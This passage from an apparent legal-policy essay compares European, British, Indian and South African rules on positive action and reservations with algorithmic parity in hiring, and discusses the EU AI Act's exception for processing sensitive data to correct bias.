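Two years later the Court accepted a very similar rule in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997). A German state gave women priority for promotion when they were equally qualified and under-represented, unless a particular man's circumstances tipped the decision toward him. The Court reasoned that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women, partly because they expect women to interrupt their careers, so equal qualifications do not give men and women equal chances. The state could correct for this if it assessed every candidate individually and let a man's particular circumstances outweigh the priority.

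As the French and British governments had argued, this "saving clause" changes nothing in an ordinary tie. Most men have no special reason to offer, so the rules in *Kalanke* and *Marschall* both favor the woman. But the clause can matter when a man does have one. In *Georg Badeck and Others* (2000), which concerned the law of another German state, Hesse, the reasons that could override the priority for women included a candidate's serious disability or long-term unemployment.

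Hesse's law went much further than a tie-break. It set binding two-year targets for hiring and promoting women, and a department that missed its targets needed special approval for each further appointment of a man. For some academic posts, the target was at least the share of women among graduates in the discipline. The Court upheld the academic targets, noting that they could affect a decision only between equally qualified candidates. It also approved of basing them on the number of people with the right training, a baseline Justice O'Connor had faulted Richmond for ignoring.

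The Court also let Hesse reserve at least half of its training places for women in occupations where they were under-represented, much as Kaiser had reserved half of its training places for Black workers in *Weber*. Hesse's places were for training rather than employment, and men could train for the same occupations in the private sector or fill the reserved places if too few women applied.

*Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000) marks the outer limit of lawful preferences for women. The University of Göteborg in Sweden was filling a chair in hydrospheric science, one of 30 professorships created to bring in more women. A selection board ranked Leif Anderson above Elisabet Fogelqvist, and most of its members thought the difference considerable. The university appointed Fogelqvist under a regulation that preferred any sufficiently qualified woman unless the gap in merit was too great. The Court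 rejected the regulation and said that limiting it to a fixed number of posts made no difference. But it said an employer may prefer a woman whose merits are "equivalent or substantially equivalent" if it assesses each candidate individually.

Some of the conflict between parity and the law is therefore specific to the United States, because a European government may openly adopt a numerical target. For example, a 2022 EU directive sets large listed companies a target of 40 percent for the under-represented sex among non-executive directors, or 33 percent among all directors. European law mainly limits the means of reaching such targets. But the contrast with the United States is smaller for sex than for race. Diane Joyce, whose interview score in *Johnson* was almost the same as her male rival's, might well have won under the European test too.

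The Court also accepts neutral criteria chosen to help women. Hesse counted skills gained by caring for children and ignored seniority unless it made someone better at the job. The Court acknowledged that such criteria generally favor women and called them legitimate. The US Justice Department might consider them unlawful proxies for sex.

### The British tie-break

The United Kingdom wrote its own tie-break into section 159 of the Equality Act 2010, which covers race and other protected characteristics as well as sex. An employer must reasonably think that people with the characteristic suffer a connected disadvantage, or that their participation in an activity is disproportionately low. It may then favor such a person in recruitment or promotion if three conditions in the Equality Act 2010 are met:

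- The person is "as qualified as" the rival.
- The employer has no policy of treating people with the characteristic more favorably.
- The preference is a proportionate way to reduce the disadvantage or raise participation.

The second condition makes the British rule narrower than the European one. *Marschall* concerned a standing priority for women, whereas a British employer has to decide each tie separately. *Positive Action vs Positive Discrimination*, a guide by the law firm DavidsonMorris, states that a rule of always choosing the under-represented group falls outside the exception.

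Cheshire Police, an English force, lost the first reported case on section 159, according to Stone King's *Employment Tribunal decides its first case on the use of Positive Action* (2019). The force had rejected Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man who had applied to be a constable. It had treated all 127 candidates who passed its selection process as equally qualified, then favored those from under-represented groups. The tribunal did not accept that so many people were equally qualified, and found that the force had directly discriminated against Furlong. The force had in effect used one very wide score band, which turned a tie-break into a general preference.

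### What a tie-break changes

In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) consider whether fair machine learning methods would count as lawful positive action in the EU. They think the Court would probably reject methods that equalize selection rates between groups with different scores, because those methods work like quotas. They suggest a tie-break that the Court might accept, which would treat two candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by at most, say, 0.05, and then prefer the one from the under-represented group.

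The difference is large even on a short list. Suppose six men and six women apply for six jobs.

| Rank | Applicant | Score | By score | With the tie-break | With parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.94 | Hired | Hired | Hired |
| 2 | Man | 0.91 | Hired | Hired | Hired |
| 3 | Man | 0.88 | Hired | Hired | Hired |
| 4 | Man | 0.85 | Hired | Hired | – |
| 5 | Man | 0.82 | Hired | Hired | – |
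| 6 | Man | 0.79 | Hired | – | – |
| 7 | Woman | 0.78 | – | Hired | Hired |
| 8 | Woman | 0.73 | – | – | Hired |
| 9 | Woman | 0.70 | – | – | Hired |
| 10–12 | Women | Below 0.70 | – | – | – |

The tie-break changes who gets one job, whereas parity changes who gets three. If only identical scores counted as equal, the tie-break would change nothing. Parity hires a woman who scored 0.70 over a man who scored 0.85, which looks like the preference the Court rejected in *Abrahamsson*. An employer could bring the tie-break closer to parity by widening the range of scores that count as equal, but would then repeat Cheshire's mistake.

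Even the narrow tie-break fails if a computer applies it automatically. Weerts and colleagues point out that the employer also needs a saving clause, so someone must be able to review and reverse each preference. They add that judges may struggle to tell whether scores of 0.90 and 0.92 represent equal qualifications, since a precise score hides how uncertain it is. In Britain, a tie-break written into code would also closely resemble the standing policy that section 159 excludes.

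An employer in Europe could still treat parity as a goal and pursue it only through outreach, training and individually reviewed tie-breaks. But it could not guarantee parity, and that guarantee is the distinguishing feature of fair affirmative action.

Weerts and colleagues also argue that many corrections are not positive action. If past recruiters underrated women, a model trained on their decisions will repeat the error, and correcting it prevents discrimination without preferring anyone. Kim makes the same argument about US law. The argument has some official support in the Netherlands. The dating app Breeze asked the country's human rights institute about adjusting an algorithm that recommended dark-skinned and non-Dutch users less often. The institute replied that the adjustment would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had a duty to act.

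This reasoning gives little support to parity. A parity constraint contains no information about which people the recruiters underrated or by how much, so it may help the wrong women or overcorrect. Weerts and colleagues therefore prefer choosing a better outcome for the model to predict or modeling the measurement error explicitly. Accuracy isn't always a defense either. In 2011 the Court barred insurers from using sex to set premiums, even though sex can help predict driving behavior and life expectancy. The US Supreme Court had ruled similarly on pensions in *Manhart*.

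### India's reserved seats

India has used reservations for government jobs and university places since the 1950s. Its constitution expressly lets the state reserve posts for "backward" classes that are under-represented in public service. For most central government jobs filled by national competition, the reserved shares are 15 percent for the Scheduled Castes (which include communities once treated as untouchable), 7.5 percent for the Scheduled Tribes and 27 percent for the Other Backward Classes.

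In *Indra Sawhney* (1992), the Indian Supreme Court held that reservations for these groups should not normally exceed half of the places, and that better-off members of the Other Backward Classes, known as the "creamy layer", do not qualify. The government later reserved another 10 percent for poorer people outside the three groups. The Court upheld this in 2022 by three votes to two, although the addition took the total above half.

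These shares are quotas in the sense US courts reject, but a group qualifies only if it is on an official list because of its disadvantage. The mathematical definition of fair affirmative action has no such requirement. The creamy layer rule also addresses part of Justice Stevens's complaint about Richmond, that preferences mostly help the members of a group who need them least.

The reservations for castes and tribes are called vertical. They are "over and above" the places that group members win on merit (*Inconsistency of Score-Elevated Reserve Policy for Indian Affirmative Action*, 2023). An institution first fills the open places with the highest scorers, whatever their group, then fills each group's reserved places with the highest-scoring remaining candidates from that group.

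Suppose a college has 100 places, reserves 27 for one group and leaves 73 open. If 15 of the 73 highest scorers belong to that group, they take open places. The group's next 27 highest scorers take the reserved places, so the group gets 42 in total. If the reservation were only a guaranteed minimum, the first 15 would count toward it, and the college would need to admit only 12 more members of the group.

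Dwork and colleagues' mapping would give a different total. If the group made up 40 percent of applicants, exact parity would give it 40 places, two fewer than under the Indian rule. If its members did better and won 30 open places, the Indian rule would give them 57, but parity would still give them 40. Parity fixes the group's number of places, whereas a vertical reservation only sets a minimum. Within the group, both methods choose the highest scorers when a test score is the only information.

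Horizontal reservations, for groups such as women and people with disabilities, are guaranteed minimums that apply across the vertical categories, which complicates selection. In *Saurav Yadav* (2020), the state of Uttar Pradesh had refused to consider women from the Other Backward Classes for open places set aside for women, and had chosen other women with lower marks. The Supreme Court ruled that open places are open to everyone. *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?* (2021) shows that when nobody belongs to more than one horizontal group, only one selection procedure now satisfies all the Court's requirements.

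The law is still unclear about people who belong to several horizontal groups, according to *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2026). Suppose a college reserves one place for a woman and another for a disabled person, and admits a disabled woman. If she counts toward both, the second place can go to the highest scorer left. If she counts toward only one, the college must admit another woman or another disabled person, which helps more members of those groups but may lower the average score. India's courts and officials have had to handle overlapping groups for decades, a problem Dwork and colleagues left for future work.

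### South Africa's sector targets

South Africa sets targets for private employers as well. Since January 2025 the labor minister has been able to set numerical targets for each economic sector. The minister, Nomakhosazana Meth, set them for 18 sectors in April 2025, and employers with at least 50 workers had to adopt matching plans from September 1, according to Moonstone's *High Court dismisses bid to halt race and gender targets* (2025). The targets cover Black people, women and people with disabilities. White people, about 7 percent of the population, hold 61.1 percent of top management jobs, according to a government report cited in The Citizen's *‘Time for meaningful change is now,’ says labour minister*.

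The underlying statute allows preferential treatment and numerical goals but excludes quotas, though critics call the targets quotas. An employer can defend a shortfall by showing, for example, that it had too few vacancies or suitable candidates. Employers still face considerable pressure, because they need to meet the targets to get the certificates required for doing business with the state (Katz 2025, *New Employment Equity Regulations and sectoral numerical targets*).

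Two employers' groups challenged the targets and asked the courts to suspend them in the meantime. The High Court refused in August 2025, and the Constitutional Court dismissed the same request on May 22, 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Labour's *Minister Nomakhosazana Meth welcomes Constitutional Court dismissal of Part A* (2026). The targets therefore remain in force, but these rulings did not decide the rest of the challenge.

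A parity algorithm would not necessarily meet targets like these, because the targets apply to a company's whole workforce and parity applies only to the people selected. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 managers belong to group S, the target is 40 within five years, and a tenth of the managers leave each year regardless of group. If S makes up 40 percent of applicants and the company hires at parity, it will have about 28 managers from S after five years. To reach 40, it would have to prefer S much more strongly than parity does, filling about 69 percent of its vacancies from the group.

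### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

These methods all require data on group membership. EU data protection law generally restricts the processing of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, who needed this data to detect and correct bias.

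An amendment passed in July 2026 replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a. The text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), extends it to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The data must be "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias, a standard that negotiators reinstated in the final deal, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. An organization must also meet six conditions:

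- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date methods such as pseudonymization.
- Only authorized people have access, and it documents that access.
- It does not pass the data to anyone else.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data.

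Another part of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but Article 4a does not require the newly covered organizations to do so.

The exception suits an audit or a one-time repair better than it suits fair affirmative action. Dwork and colleagues' procedure requires each person's group membership for every decision, so a company applying it to ethnicity would need the data for as long as it used the procedure, while the deletion rule is designed for cases where the company eventually stops needing the data.

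The amendment presents Article 4a as a legal basis for processing data, so "correction" should not be read as permission to equalize outcomes. Equal treatment rules still govern what a company may do with what it learns. A recruitment firm could lawfully use ethnicity data to discover that its model underrates one group, but still discriminate unlawfully if it closed the gap by automatically giving that group a lower cutoff.
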